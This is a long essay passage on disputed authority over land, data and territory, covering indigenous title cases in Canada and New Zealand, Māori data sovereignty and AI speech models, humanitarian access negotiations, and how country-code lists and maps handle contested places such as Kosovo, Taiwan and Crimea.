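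The Cowichan Tribes, unlike the Nuchatlaht, included private land in their claim, which covered about 1,846 acres around Tl'uqtinus, a former summer village on the Fraser River in what is now the city of Richmond. The trial lasted 513 days, and Seaman, in *The Cowichan decision confirms Aboriginal title in an urban area*, thinks it was probably the longest in Canadian history. In August 2025 Justice Barbara Young declared that the Cowichan had Aboriginal title to part of the area, including land that other people own in fee simple, the ordinary form of full private ownership. OKT Law's *The Historic Cowichan Decision* (2025) describes this as the first such declaration by a Canadian court, and notes that she also ordered the return of some fee simple land.

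The Cowichan had asked the court to invalidate certain government titles, and Young left private owners' titles standing. But she called Aboriginal title a "prior and senior right", according to Wikipedia's *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada*, and held that the Crown had unjustifiably infringed it by granting the land to others. British Columbia's land registry is meant to let buyers rely on the register without investigating past ownership. Mondaq's *Cowichan decision raises questions around fee simple titles* concludes from the judgment that Aboriginal title can in some circumstances defeat a registered title.

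Young did not decide what the senior right allows the Cowichan to do on a private lot, leaving that to negotiation and later lawsuits. Owners find this uncertainty difficult. John Carpay, a campaigner who wants private titles to prevail, reports in *BC should repeal DRIPA and protect homeowners' property titles* that nobody has recorded a sale in the area since the ruling, and that appraisers have modelled commercial values 40% to 70% lower. Powless (2026) notes in *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case* that the Cowichan are not claiming private owners' lands. Both reports can be true, because buyers may avoid the area over a risk that never materialises.

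New Brunswick's Court of Appeal took a different approach three months after Young. According to Carpay, it refused to declare Aboriginal title over private lots, because two exclusive rights cannot exist over the same land, and indicated that the government should pay compensation instead. This protects people who bought in good faith, but it also turns a nation's right to land into a right to money because of sales the nation never agreed to. Displaced owners in Cyprus objected to much the same exchange.

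The largest landowner in the Cowichan area, Montrose Properties, complained that it had been left out of the trial, but in June 2026 a judge refused to reopen the case. She called the attempt an "abuse of process for relitigation", according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case* (2026). Carpay says the main arguments on appeal will be heard in November 2027.

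### The Wet'suwet'en chiefs and councils

Even a nation with undisputed authority has to act through somebody. Coastal GasLink wanted to build a 670-kilometre gas pipeline across northern British Columbia, partly through Wet'suwet'en territory. It signed agreements with all twenty elected First Nation councils along the route, including several Wet'suwet'en ones, but the hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en clans refused their consent.

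Canada's Indian Act set up the elected councils, mainly to run reserves, small parcels of land around the villages. The hereditary chiefs hold their names under Wet'suwet'en law and claim authority over the whole territory, about 22,000 square kilometres. They also brought the *Delgamuukw* case, but the Supreme Court ordered a new trial that never took place, so no court has declared who holds the title.

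Each side had a reasonable case. The councils were elected, and the agreements offered jobs and money to communities that needed both. The chiefs could argue that a council with delegated power over a village cannot sign away a valley that was never part of its reserve. Some hereditary chiefs supported the pipeline, and others stripped three of these supporters of their titles, so the division was not simply between elected and hereditary leaders.

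In December 2019 Justice Marguerite Church of the province's Supreme Court granted the company an injunction against people blocking its work. She reasoned that indigenous customary law generally has no effect in Canadian law until a treaty, statute or court declaration recognises it. This is weak legal pluralism, under which the company had all the permission it needed. Police cleared the blockades, supporters of the blockades stopped trains across the country in early 2020, and workers finished the pipeline in 2023.

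In May 2020, after the worst of the protests, the federal and provincial governments signed a memorandum with the hereditary chiefs that accepted that title to the land belongs to Wet'suwet'en houses under their own system of government. Elected chiefs then complained that nobody had consulted them. Within a few months, the state had treated each group in turn as the one with authority.

Governments often make this worse by choosing the representative themselves. New Zealand once recognised a body called Tūhoronuku to negotiate for Ngāpuhi, the country's largest iwi, but hapū (sub-tribes) rejected it and it collapsed after legal challenges. RNZ's *Ngāpuhi leaders challenge government over 'rushed' and 'divisive' Treaty settlement process* (2026) quotes elders who think a new process is repeating the mistake. A state has some reason to prefer whoever is ready to sign a settlement, and an outsider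 who accepts the state's choice adopts that bias without noticing.

### Two peoples on the Chatham Islands

Indigenous nations also dispute land with each other. The Musqueam and Tsawwassen First Nations opposed the Cowichan claim in court. A much older dispute concerns the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, where the Moriori had lived for centuries.

In 1835 around 900 members of two Māori iwi, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived in the Chatham Islands by ship. The Moriori, who already lived there, decided to keep their ancestral ban on killing, and the newcomers killed many of them and enslaved the rest. In 1870 a colonial land court awarded more than nine-tenths of the islands to Ngāti Mutunga. The court accepted that conquest gave rights under Māori custom, and it looked mainly at who held the land around 1840, when British rule began, though a date ten years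 earlier would have made the Moriori the owners of all of it.

Ngāti Mutunga and Moriori authority are both older than the state, so a preference for inherent authority does not help an outsider choose between them. A promise to respect indigenous law does not help either, because Ngāti Mutunga custom recognised conquest and Moriori custom forbade it.

The government has settled with each people separately. The New Zealand Government's *Advancing Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri settlement* (2026) announces NZ$13 million in financial redress for Ngāti Mutunga and a further NZ$5 million for cultural revitalisation. A separate deed covers the arrangements shared with the Moriori. Te Ao Māori News' *Ngāi Tai ki Tōrere initials Treaty deed of settlement* (2026) quotes the minister on a similar but smaller arrangement on the mainland, over 5,000 hectares, between the neighbouring Ngāi Tai and Te Whānau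 a Apanui. Sharing lets both groups use a place without a ruling on who owns it. On the Chathams, it also leaves the results of the 1835 invasion largely intact, which is easier for the invaders' descendants to accept.

### Whether consent is a veto

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. Only Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, and all four have since endorsed it. Its best-known standard is free, prior and informed consent, which means that the people concerned agree to a project without coercion, before the decision is made, and knowing what the project will do to them.

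Under Articles 10 and 29 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, states may not relocate indigenous peoples or store hazardous materials on their land without their consent. Article 32, which covers mines, dams and pipelines, requires states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent. Those who deny that consent is a veto rely on that phrase, since a state can seek consent without obtaining it. Their opponents answer that a consultation is not a request for consent if refusal cannot change the outcome.

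James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous rights, proposed an intermediate reading of the declaration in 2009. He denied that it gives a general veto, but thought that a significant, direct impact on a people's life or land creates a strong presumption against going ahead without its consent. *Tsilhqot'in* sets a similar rule for nations with proven title. Anyone who wants to use the land needs their consent, unless the government can justify overriding them.

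The word "veto" blurs the difference between refusing a company and refusing a state. A farmer can refuse to sell a field to a pipeline company, and nobody calls this a veto over energy policy, because the government can still take the field by law and pay for it. Giving an indigenous nation the same power against a company seems modest. People who regard the nation as sovereign will make the much larger claim that it has the power to stop the government as well.

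The declaration is not a treaty, so its force in court depends on national law. British Columbia passed a statute in 2019 to align its laws with the declaration, and in December 2025 the province's appeals court gave that statute immediate legal effect in a case about mining claims. Carpay reports that a new Conservative government has promised to repeal it. Even a strong right of consent would not have decided the Wet'suwet'en case, because some claimants had consented to the company's request and others had refused. Giving every claimant a veto would have settled the dispute about representation in favour of those who refused.

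### Who controls a recording

Article 31 of the declaration extends indigenous peoples' control to their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. Researchers had long collected blood samples, health records and songs from indigenous communities, which often never saw the results.

First Nations in Canada responded in 1998 with the OCAP principles, which set four conditions for research on their communities. Ownership means a community collectively owns information about itself, as a person owns their personal information. Control means the community decides how researchers collect and use that information. Access means it can see its data wherever it is held. Possession means it physically holds the data, which makes the other conditions much easier to enforce.

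The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, apply to indigenous peoples everywhere. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They are meant to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientists make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all the FAIR principles and still harm the people it describes, for example by showing a mining company where a tribe's burial sites are.

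Advocates of Māori data sovereignty claim authority over data that Māori produce, and over data about Māori and the places they have ties to. Shedlock, interviewed in The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, calls individual ownership of data "a very Pākehā" (New Zealand European) idea. A genealogy, for instance, may describe hundreds of relatives, so under this view no single relative can consent to its publication.

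Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster that belongs to five iwi in the far north of New Zealand, has turned these ideas into working rules. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that by 2017 the broadcaster had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers. Transcribing them by hand was too slow, so it built software that recognises spoken Māori.

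The broadcaster Te Hiku Media releases its tools under a kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* grants access to people whose intentions agree with tikanga, Māori customs and protocols. The licence prohibits uses including surveillance, tracking and building collections of Māori language data (Kukutai, 2024). People who record themselves in Te Hiku Media's pronunciation app keep ownership of their recordings, and the broadcaster describes itself as the guardian of what they share.

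An open licence would let more people build tools for the Māori language. Te Hiku Media, the broadcaster, refuses to grant one because the people with the money and computers to use open data are mostly not Māori, and it argues that opening access would let outsiders colonise Māori "digitally". This is a strong argument in a country where the state once punished children for speaking Māori at school and companies could now sell the language back to those children's grandchildren. The drawback is that a Māori programmer with no link to the broadcaster also has to ask permission.

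Other Māori think the licence does not go far enough. In *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, Taiuru (2021) complains that discussions of data sovereignty usually ignore traditional Māori forms of ownership, and proposes five alternatives based on Te Hiku Media's licence. Like the Wet'suwet'en, Māori can agree that they have authority over a recording but disagree about which of them holds it.

### Free to copy

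Suppose that in 1960 a radio station recorded an elder reciting his genealogy. The copyright in the recording has expired, and the genealogy never had any, because it is generations old and has no identifiable author. Anyone may therefore copy either under ordinary law, but under tikanga (Māori customary law) the descendants may decide who recites the genealogy, and their authority has no fixed term.

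A licence closes this gap only partly. It binds only people who agree to it, so a company that finds a copy on another website can ignore it. In practice, Te Hiku Media protects its models by keeping possession of them and letting outsiders use them only through its software. Contracts can protect material that passes between institutions. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) listed the conditions under which the public broadcaster gave Te Hiku Media archive recordings to train its tools. The conditions ruled out financial gain and any reuse beyond what the two had agreed.

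New Zealand's Supreme Court accepted in 2022 that tikanga can shape the country's common law, so a judge there might give some weight to the descendants' claim. A developer that trains its models in California or Tokyo would probably never face that claim in a New Zealand court. Japan lets developers copy most works to train AI, and the EU lets them copy works they can lawfully access unless the copyright holder has opted out.

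In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including more than 1,300 hours in Māori. Te Hiku Media objected that nobody had asked Māori speakers, but it could not easily show that OpenAI had broken a law.

Large developers have since made most of their concessions to copyright holders. In 2025 several, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed an EU code of practice that commits them to respect machine-readable opt-outs when they collect data. The same year Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. If one of those books was an anthropologist's collection of a tribe's stories, the payment goes to the author and publisher, and the tribe has no claim to it.

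Some developers now collect speech with permission instead of scraping it. In November 2025 Meta released a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages. It paid native speakers for some of the recordings, but published those recordings under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. In February 2026 Google released WAXAL, a collection of speech in African languages that others can download while Google's African partners keep ownership. These projects meet the usual standard of individual consent, but they do not give a community the power to refuse a particular use later, which is what CARE means by authority to control.

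In 2025 the Mozilla Foundation opened a platform where communities can share datasets on terms they write themselves. The Spinoff reports that Te Hiku Media's models use only material that people contributed with full consent, including around 1,000 hours of Māori speech. This is a small fraction of the data used to train Whisper, but it is enough for a model of one language.

An AI agent that gathers training data could check each file for a copyright notice and each website for an opt-out. It would find neither for the 1960 recording, so it would download the file. To learn whether anyone objected, it would have to identify the descendants of the people the elder was naming and ask them.

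## How humanitarian organisations work with rival authorities

In a war, aid workers can't wait for courts or foreign ministries to decide who has authority over a place. If people in the homeowner's town need insulin and North's soldiers hold the road, aid workers have to ask those soldiers to let a truck through, and South may take offence at the request. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), founded in 1863, and the agencies that followed it have developed ways to make such requests without taking a position on which side the town belongs to.

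### Four principles

Most humanitarian organisations commit themselves to four principles:

- Humanity means that the purpose of the work is to save lives and relieve suffering.
- Impartiality means giving aid according to need alone.
- Neutrality means taking no side in the conflict.
- Independence means deciding what to do without direction from governments, donors or armies.

Impartiality and neutrality can conflict. Suppose North's side of a front line has 9,000 hungry people and South's has 1,000. An impartial agency sends nine-tenths of its food to North's side, and South may conclude that the agency favours North. If the agency split the food equally to look neutral, each hungry person on South's side would get nine times as much as each one on North's.

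The Centre of Competence on Humanitarian Negotiation (CCHN), which the ICRC and four other organisations founded in 2016, publishes a field manual for people who negotiate access. Neutrality does not stop a negotiator from siding with victims, such as children recruited by an armed group (CCHN, 2019). But if one party is fighting to drive certain people out, it will see anyone who helps them as an enemy.

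The manual advises negotiators to be sceptical of their own claims to independence. It traces the humanitarian principles to the political culture of mid-1960s Europe, which revered national sovereignty and preferred international norms to local custom. If that is right, the principles slightly favour states, and a rebel commander or a customary chief may notice this before the aid worker does.

### An offer that changes nobody's status

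A government at war with rebels has a reason to keep aid workers from meeting them, since a meeting could look like recognition. *Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949*, which covers conflicts inside a state, addresses this concern. It provides that an impartial humanitarian body such as the ICRC may offer its services to the parties to the conflict, and that applying the article does not affect the parties' legal status.

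"Parties to the conflict" covers the government and the rebels without ranking them. The government can't treat the offer as a hostile act, because it agreed in advance that such bodies may make offers. The rebels can't cite an ICRC visit as evidence of recognition. The ICRC's first commentary on the conventions, from 1952, concluded that states would never have adopted the article without its last sentence. For wars between states, a 1977 protocol provides that applying the conventions does not affect the status of a territory either, so North and South could both admit the insulin without conceding the town.

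A humanitarian organisation's right to offer help does not include a right to deliver it. In an invented CCHN example, a charity claims a legal right to enter a refugee camp. An official replies that his country never ratified the Refugee Convention, that the laws of war give the charity no right of access, and that the UN's own humanitarian principles require the host state's consent. The charity also claims immunity from taxes, but that immunity belongs to the UN agency and the foreign donor that hired it. The charity loses each of these legal arguments and still needs the official's agreement.

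### Confidential dialogue

The ICRC did not originally intend to work in the field. National Red Cross societies asked it to send relief workers because people saw the societies as too close to their own governments. The ICRC says the treaties formally recognised this role only later.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks whoever runs a prison, recognised or not, to let its delegates see all the prisoners, talk to them in private, record their names and return for further visits. The delegates then report their findings only to the prison's authorities. A commander who expects the findings to be published will probably refuse access, so confidentiality is part of what the ICRC offers in exchange. In 1999 the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that judges may not make ICRC staff testify about what they have seen.

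The ICRC's promise of confidentiality has limits. Under rules it published in 2005, the ICRC may publicly denounce a party if four conditions hold: the violations are major and repeated, its staff witnessed them or reliable sources have established them, confidential appeals have failed to stop them, and publicity would serve the victims.

### A negotiation, step by step

CCHN divides a negotiation among three roles. The frontline negotiator meets the other side, a support team tests her analysis, and a "mandator", usually a senior manager, gives her authority and limits. One of the manual's cases concerns a medical charity that announced the closure of its hospital because fewer people needed war surgery. Armed tribesmen, siding with the hospital's guards, then confined nine of its staff to their residence for almost a week. The charity would proceed roughly as follows:

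1. It maps the parties and their influence. The government calls the matter a private labour dispute, and the police will not act without the tribal leaders' support. The leaders are therefore the people to persuade, and the team looks for others whom they trust.
2. It separates positions from interests. The leaders demand that the hospital stay open, that the guards keep their jobs, and that families of dead and wounded guards get compensation. Their reasoning is that nobody consulted them and that holding the staff is the best way to be heard. Underneath are unemployment, the tribe's reputation, and fear of losing the only health provider still working in the district.
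3. It sets limits in advance. The negotiator gets six months and confidential instructions. She must insist on the release of the staff, but she may postpone the closure and look for another organisation to take over the hospital and the charity's obligations to the guards.
4. It refers decisions beyond the mandate upwards. The mandate names the points at which she has to go back to the mandator before discussing anything further.

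The charity wants to close the hospital and the leaders want it open. These positions are incompatible, but the two sides' interests are compatible because a new operator could keep both the hospital and the jobs.

For the first step, the manual charts everyone with influence over the counterpart by how local they are and how much they want change. In its example, a group that wants to visit a governor's police stations could reach him through a foreign army and then a friendly country's diplomats, or through an association of mothers of missing people, then religious leaders, then his brother. The chart leaves out anyone who has no influence on the governor, even the people the aid is for. That is reasonable for planning how to persuade him, but an agency that used the chart for other purposes would overlook the people it serves.

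Limits matter most when the other side asks for something improper. In another of the manual's cases, a governor's friend wants $500 in cash for each truck, and his security officer wants the names and addresses of the charity's female staff. The mandator can waive limits set by the charity's own policies, but not those set by law, including the laws of donor countries and of the countries where the charity banks.

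Some organisations leave these limits vague so that staff can find "practical solutions" without telling headquarters. CCHN calls this "don't ask, don't tell". It accepts that the practice is flexible, but warns that the arrangements rarely stay secret and that organisations learn nothing from them.

### Language models as advisers

Some negotiators already prepare with ChatGPT. In *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 fill in two of the manual's templates for an anonymised real case, 30 times each, and compared the results with practitioners' versions. The average similarity scores were 0.93 and 0.92, out of a maximum of 1. The model took seconds, while the practitioners took a week or more. The researchers concluded that the model was about as accurate as the practitioners, but similarity scores can't show this because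 they measure how alike two texts are overall. A summary that swapped the two sides' demands might score nearly as well.

*ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (Ma, Mei and colleagues, 2024) draws on work with 32 frontline negotiators. The negotiators preferred tools that analysed a case and set out options with their risks over tools that recommended a strategy. They worried about confidentiality, Western bias, and how governments would react if they learned that an AI had helped. Errors bothered them less, because they already check information with colleagues. One described drinking tea with a counterpart for weeks before the counterpart was ready to discuss business, which a model could not have done for the negotiator.

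The best evidence on whether the tools help is a randomised experiment. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) gave 800 people 15 minutes to read 15 documents and prepare to negotiate with a militia member who controlled a refugee camp. Participants had no AI, a plain chatbot, or an AI tool built around the manual's templates. The researchers scored written answers by the share of relevant points they covered. AI raised coverage by 3.65 percentage points on average, and coverage was 2.36 points higher with the templates than with the plain chatbot.

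AI did not detectably help participants see what could go wrong with the deals they proposed, and they seldom asked it to check or challenge an analysis. These gaps are serious because a negotiator who misses a risk may get somebody killed. Participants who used AI also felt less ownership of their preparation. The participants were recruited online, about half had no negotiating experience, and more than half of those who started were not included in the analysis. Experts might benefit less from AI, or they might be better at noticing what the model left out.

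### North-west Syria

In July 2014 the Security Council authorised UN agencies to bring aid into Syria through four border crossings. The agencies had to notify the government in Damascus but did not need its consent. By July 2020 Russia and China had used their vetoes to cut the four crossings to one, Bab al-Hawa on the Turkish border. It led to an area controlled by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group on the Council's sanctions list. About four million people there needed aid.

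On 11 July 2023 Russia vetoed a nine-month renewal. Two days later Damascus offered to allow deliveries for six months if the UN did not communicate with groups that Damascus called terrorist. The UN objected because it could hardly send trucks through an armed group's territory without talking to the group. In August the two sides reached an understanding that let the UN keep dealing with all parties, and deliveries resumed in September.

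The trucks and the crossing were the same as before, and the UN still needed the cooperation of the same armed group. But the group's enemy, the government, had replaced the Council as the source of permission, although it controlled neither the crossing nor the land behind it. Some lawyers had argued since 2014 that the Council's authorisation was unnecessary, because a government may not arbitrarily refuse impartial relief, and many private charities crossed without it. The UN was more cautious and relied on the authorisation, which gave Russia a veto over its deliveries.

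Hayat Tahrir al-Sham led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and its leader became Syria's president. If the UN had accepted the condition about terrorist groups, it would have had no working contacts with the country's next government.

### Women staff in Afghanistan

On 24 December 2022 the Taliban, whose government only Russia has recognised, ordered aid organisations to stop Afghan women from coming to work. In much of the country a man cannot interview or examine a woman he is not related to, so an agency with only male staff would miss many women in need. Complying would therefore violate impartiality, but leaving would take aid away from people who had no part in the decision.

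Agencies with the same principles responded differently to the ban. Save the Children, CARE and the Norwegian Refugee Council suspended most of their work the next day, while others carried on where they could. Over the following weeks, organisations negotiated exemptions, mostly for health and education, and some local officials quietly allowed more than the ban permitted. The manual's method would predict this, since officials responsible for a province's clinics have different interests from the leaders in Kandahar who issued the ban.

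In April 2023 the Taliban extended its ban on Afghan women working for NGOs to the UN. The UN told all of its roughly 3,300 Afghan staff, men included, to stay away from its offices, and refused to replace women with men. Many women worked from home. This compromise kept aid moving but left the ban in place, and in September 2025 Taliban forces stopped Afghan women from entering UN compounds. The UN's refugee agency then closed the centres where it gave cash to returning refugees, because it could not interview the women among them without female staff.

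### Detained UN workers in Yemen

The Iran-backed Houthis hold Yemen's capital and much of its north, and are fighting the internationally recognised, Saudi-backed government. In June 2024 they seized 13 UN staff in a series of raids, according to Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026). After further arrests, the UN paused its work in Saada, a Houthi stronghold, in February 2025. The New Arab's *UN faces criticism after Yemeni employee dies in Houthi custody* reports that the Houthis held 70 current and five former UN employees by early November 2026. More than half of the detained UN staff had worked for the World Food Programme.

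Human Rights Watch's *Houthis Prosecute UN, Civil Society Staff in Yemen* (2026) reported that the Houthis had sent at least six detainees to prosecutors on 23 August. By October at least eight had been sent, all on spying charges that can carry the death penalty, according to Patrika's *यमन में हूतियों की कैद में 77 UN कर्मचारी* (2026). The manual may unintentionally make such charges easier to bring, because it advises negotiators to collect precise information about an area and map who influences its rulers. A suspicious security service could mistake a file of such information for a spy's.

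On 31 October 2026 the UN announced that Mohammad al-Shami, a Yemeni who worked for its human rights office, had died in Houthi custody. The Houthis had not let his family see or speak to him in more than two years. He was the second UN employee known to have died in their custody. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, demanded an independent investigation but still called the Houthis "the de facto authorities", a term for people who govern without general recognition (The Straits Times, *UN demands probe into death of its employee in Houthi custody*).

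The UN has publicly asked the Houthis many times to release its detained staff, and has appealed to the Security Council and to countries with influence. Its deputy spokesman, Farhan Haq, conceded that this had not brought the results it needed (quoted in Yeni Şafak's *UN condemns Houthi video of detained staff 'forced statement'* (2026)). Critics accuse the UN of being too lenient with the Houthis and of treating Yemeni staff differently from foreigners, but its strongest remaining threat is to withdraw aid, which would mostly harm hungry Yemenis.

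### Diversion, legitimacy and silence

The most common complaint about aid in such places is that rulers take a share of it. Natasha Hall, Karam Shaar and Munqeth Othman Agha estimated in 2021 that the government in Damascus had taken 51 cents of every aid dollar spent in Syria in 2020 by making UN agencies exchange money at an artificial rate. In Afghanistan, a US government watchdog found in 2024 that US-funded groups had paid the Taliban at least $10.9 million in taxes and fees.

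Agencies reply that nobody can work in these places without some loss, and that the alternative is to let people starve. This argument is much stronger for Afghanistan, where the loss was a tiny part of American aid, than for Syria, where the government gained about as much as the people in need. Agencies and donors can also put pressure on the authorities. In June 2019 the World Food Programme suspended part of its food aid in Sanaa until the Houthis agreed to the biometric registration of recipients, and in 2020 the Houthis dropped a planned 2% levy on aid after donors threatened cuts.

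Critics also say that contact confers legitimacy. Common Article 3 settles only the legal question. A commander can still pose for photographs with a UN official, and residents who get flour in his territory may credit him for it. Humanitarians can rightly answer that he governs whether or not they meet him, but a ruler who doesn't have to pay for clinics can spend more on soldiers. An agency can reduce these effects, though not remove them, by handing out the flour itself and refusing to let officials choose who gets it.

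Critics who say that silence protects abusers can point to a terrible precedent. In October 1942 the ICRC decided against issuing a public appeal about the treatment of civilians in the war, although its leaders knew that Germany was murdering Jews. It has since acknowledged this as a failure. French doctors who had worked in the Nigerian civil war also objected to its silence there, and helped to found Médecins Sans Frontières in 1971. The usual defence is that the ICRC stays quiet and keeps its access while Human Rights Watch and others publish. This seems right as long as others can find out what is happening, but if the only outsiders who have seen inside a prison have promised not to talk, nobody can publish what is happening there.

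### What neutrality depends on

North and South can accept an aid agency that has opinions about the town as long as they expect it not to act on them, and a narrow purpose makes this easier to believe. Letting the ICRC see prisoners concedes little, because the ICRC wants nothing else. The UN's food agencies, by contrast, belong to the same organisation as a human rights office, a peace envoy and a Security Council that has sanctioned Houthi leaders since 2014. This doesn't excuse the arrests, but it helps explain why people are less persuaded when the UN says it is only there to help.

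It takes time for commanders to trust a humanitarian organisation to keep information confidential. A commander deciding whether to admit the ICRC can consider how it handled previous commanders' secrets. A new organisation with the same principles has no such record, and one agency caught passing information to an army can ruin the reputation of the others.

Both sides have to be able to withdraw their consent. The authority can expel the agency and the agency can leave, so each has some reason to keep its commitments. In Yemen, the UN is much less free to withdraw because its detained staff cannot leave.

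Finally, somebody has to answer for each decision. When a negotiator agrees to an armed escort, her mandator can overrule her, a donor can question both of them, and the other side knows whom to blame if the terms change.

An AI agent that files forms for anyone who asks would have almost none of this. Its purpose is as broad as its users' requests, its developer probably comes from a country that backs one of the claimants, and neither North nor South has agreed to let it operate in the town. If it registers the homeowner's house and South objects, South has no obvious person to contact.

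## How registries and maps avoid deciding who owns a territory

An aid worker can ask North's soldiers to let insulin through without discussing who owns the town. People who keep maps and registries find that question harder to avoid, because a map has to draw the border somewhere and a database usually has a single field for the country. They usually copy somebody else's list, agree on an ambiguous name, record who controls the territory, or show each audience the version it expects.

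### Copying a list

Country domains on the internet, such as .fr for France, follow ISO 3166, a list of codes that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) maintains. Jon Postel ran the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which oversaw the domains. He wrote in *Domain Name System Structure and Delegation* (1994) that IANA was "not in the business of deciding what is and what is not a country". He used ISO's list because ISO had a procedure for deciding which places belonged on it.

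ISO doesn't really decide either. Its list depends on a chain of other bodies:

1. ISO takes the names of countries from two UN sources, a terminology bulletin and a list of codes for use in statistics. It gives a new UN member a code once the UN notifies it, according to ISO's *The International Standard for country codes and codes for their subdivisions*.
2. The UN's statisticians disclaim any view on the matter. The UN Statistics Division's *Standard Country or Area Codes for Statistical Use* (1999) opens with a note that its designations imply no opinion on the legal status of any country or territory.
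3. Governments decide who joins the UN. The General Assembly votes on the Security Council's recommendation, which any of the five permanent members can veto.

So the technicians have passed the question to diplomats, who answer it for their own reasons. But the two groups are not completely separate, because ICANN, which is now responsible for the domain system, is one of the fifteen bodies represented on the agency that maintains ISO's list.

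ISO generally gives country codes only to UN members and their dependencies. Roughly a hundred states recognise Kosovo, but it has no official code and therefore no country-code internet domain. ISO leaves some letter combinations, including XA to XZ, for users to define, and the European Commission uses XK for Kosovo. But these codes don't come with a domain, and ISO warns that they are not compatible between different users. A Kosovar filling in an online form may not find Kosovo in the menu.

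Being on the list makes a territory eligible for a domain but does not guarantee one, because the list does not settle who represents the territory. Western Sahara has the code EH, but in 2007 ICANN had two rival applications to run .eh and approved neither. Under Postel's memo, the interested parties are supposed to agree on a manager, and IANA generally changes nothing until they do.

Taiwan has a working domain, .tw, but ISO follows the UN and lists it as "Taiwan, Province of China" in its country codes. Taiwan sued ISO in Switzerland over the name, and in 2010 the Swiss supreme court held that the civil courts could not hear the claim. Registries gain the most from relying on ISO's list, because they can refer every complaint to somebody else. Existing UN members also gain a say over who else gets a code, but the places that are left off the list, or listed under a name they reject, never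 agreed to this arrangement.

### Kosovo's asterisk

Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, but Serbia still claimed it. Both wanted to take part in meetings of Balkan governments, but Serbia would not accept Kosovo there as a state. In early 2012, EU mediators got them to agree on a text, *Regional representation*, which makes "Kosovo*" the only name for use in regional cooperation. The asterisk leads to a footnote, which says that the name is "without prejudice to positions on status" and in line with two documents.

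Serbia can point to Security Council resolution 1244, which put Kosovo under UN administration in 1999 and reaffirmed the territorial integrity of Yugoslavia, the state that Serbia succeeded. Kosovo can point to the International Court of Justice's 2010 opinion that Kosovo's declaration of independence did not violate international law. Neither government had to change its view of the document the other relies on.

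The arrangement is less ambiguous about what Kosovo may do. Its representatives speak for themselves at all regional meetings and sign new agreements, which is most of what a government needs at a meeting about roads or electricity. *Kosovo*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, says the deal also helped Serbia qualify as a candidate for EU membership. Both governments agreed to the footnote, though opposition parties on both sides attacked it, and the EU had something to offer each government.

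The footnote covers only regional cooperation, so it does not help ISO decide whether to issue a code, or help a bank decide whether a Kosovo court may freeze an account. Even after agreeing to leave Kosovo's status unsettled, the two sides argued about whether a nameplate had to carry the whole footnote or only the asterisk.

### "Chinese Taipei"

Athletes from Taiwan, whose status as a state is disputed, compete at the Olympics as "Chinese Taipei". In 1979 the International Olympic Committee readmitted China and told Taiwan's Olympic committee to change its name, flag and anthem. Taiwan's committee went to court in Switzerland, then accepted the new name in a 1981 agreement.

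A name that is ambiguous in one language may not be ambiguous in another. In English, the "Chinese" in "Chinese Taipei" can refer to a culture or to a state, so each side can read the name as it likes. But Chinese has different words for the two. *Zhonghua Taibei* is closer to the cultural sense, while *Zhongguo Taibei* uses the ordinary name of the country and suggests that Taipei belongs to it. The two Olympic committees agreed on *Zhonghua* in 1989, but Chinese state media have often used *Zhongguo* when reporting on the team.

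In a 2018 referendum, about 55% of voters in Taiwan rejected applying to compete as "Taiwan". This is weak evidence that they liked the existing name, because the International Olympic Committee had warned that their athletes could lose the right to compete if Taiwan tried to change it. The arrangement lets the athletes take part in the Games and gives Beijing a rule that keeps the word "Taiwan" off the scoreboard. I would say Taiwan puts up with the name, even though its Olympic committee signed an agreement, because its athletes had no alternative to the Olympics. Kosovo, by contrast, could have refused its footnote and still sent a team to its own matches.

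### Mapping who is in control

OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that volunteers edit under what they call the "on the ground" rule. If the name on a street sign differs from the one in the official register, they use the name on the sign, because a driver needs to match the map to the street.

It is harder to draw borders without deciding who owns a territory. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Information for officials and diplomats of countries and entities with disputed territories* (2013) says that mappers record the one set of borders that, in their opinion, "is most widely internationally recognised and best meets realities on the ground". This assumes that the recognised border and the actual one are the same. Six months after the foundation approved the policy, Russia annexed Crimea, which most states still regard as Ukrainian.

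The Data Working Group, the volunteers who settle editing disputes, first kept Crimea inside both Russia and Ukraine and marked it as disputed. In the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Working Group Minutes/DWG 2014-06-05 Special Crimea* (2014), they conceded that this was not a good long-term solution and that software using the data might have trouble with it. An agent would face the same double counting if it tried to place the homeowner's town in both North and South.

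In November 2018 the group put Crimea in Russia alone for as long as Russia controlled it, but took no stance on whether that control was legal, according to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Working Group Minutes/DWG 2018-11-14 Crimea* (2018). Ukrainian mappers did not accept that control could be separated from legality. OpenStreetMap Ukraine's *The Ukrainian community declares disagreement with the DWG decision* (2018) called the change a direct threat to Ukraine's sovereignty and pointed out that the EU, the UN and many others recognised its borders. The foundation's board reversed the decision less than four weeks later, as its secretary, van Exel, announced in *Board decision on Crimea complaint* (2018).

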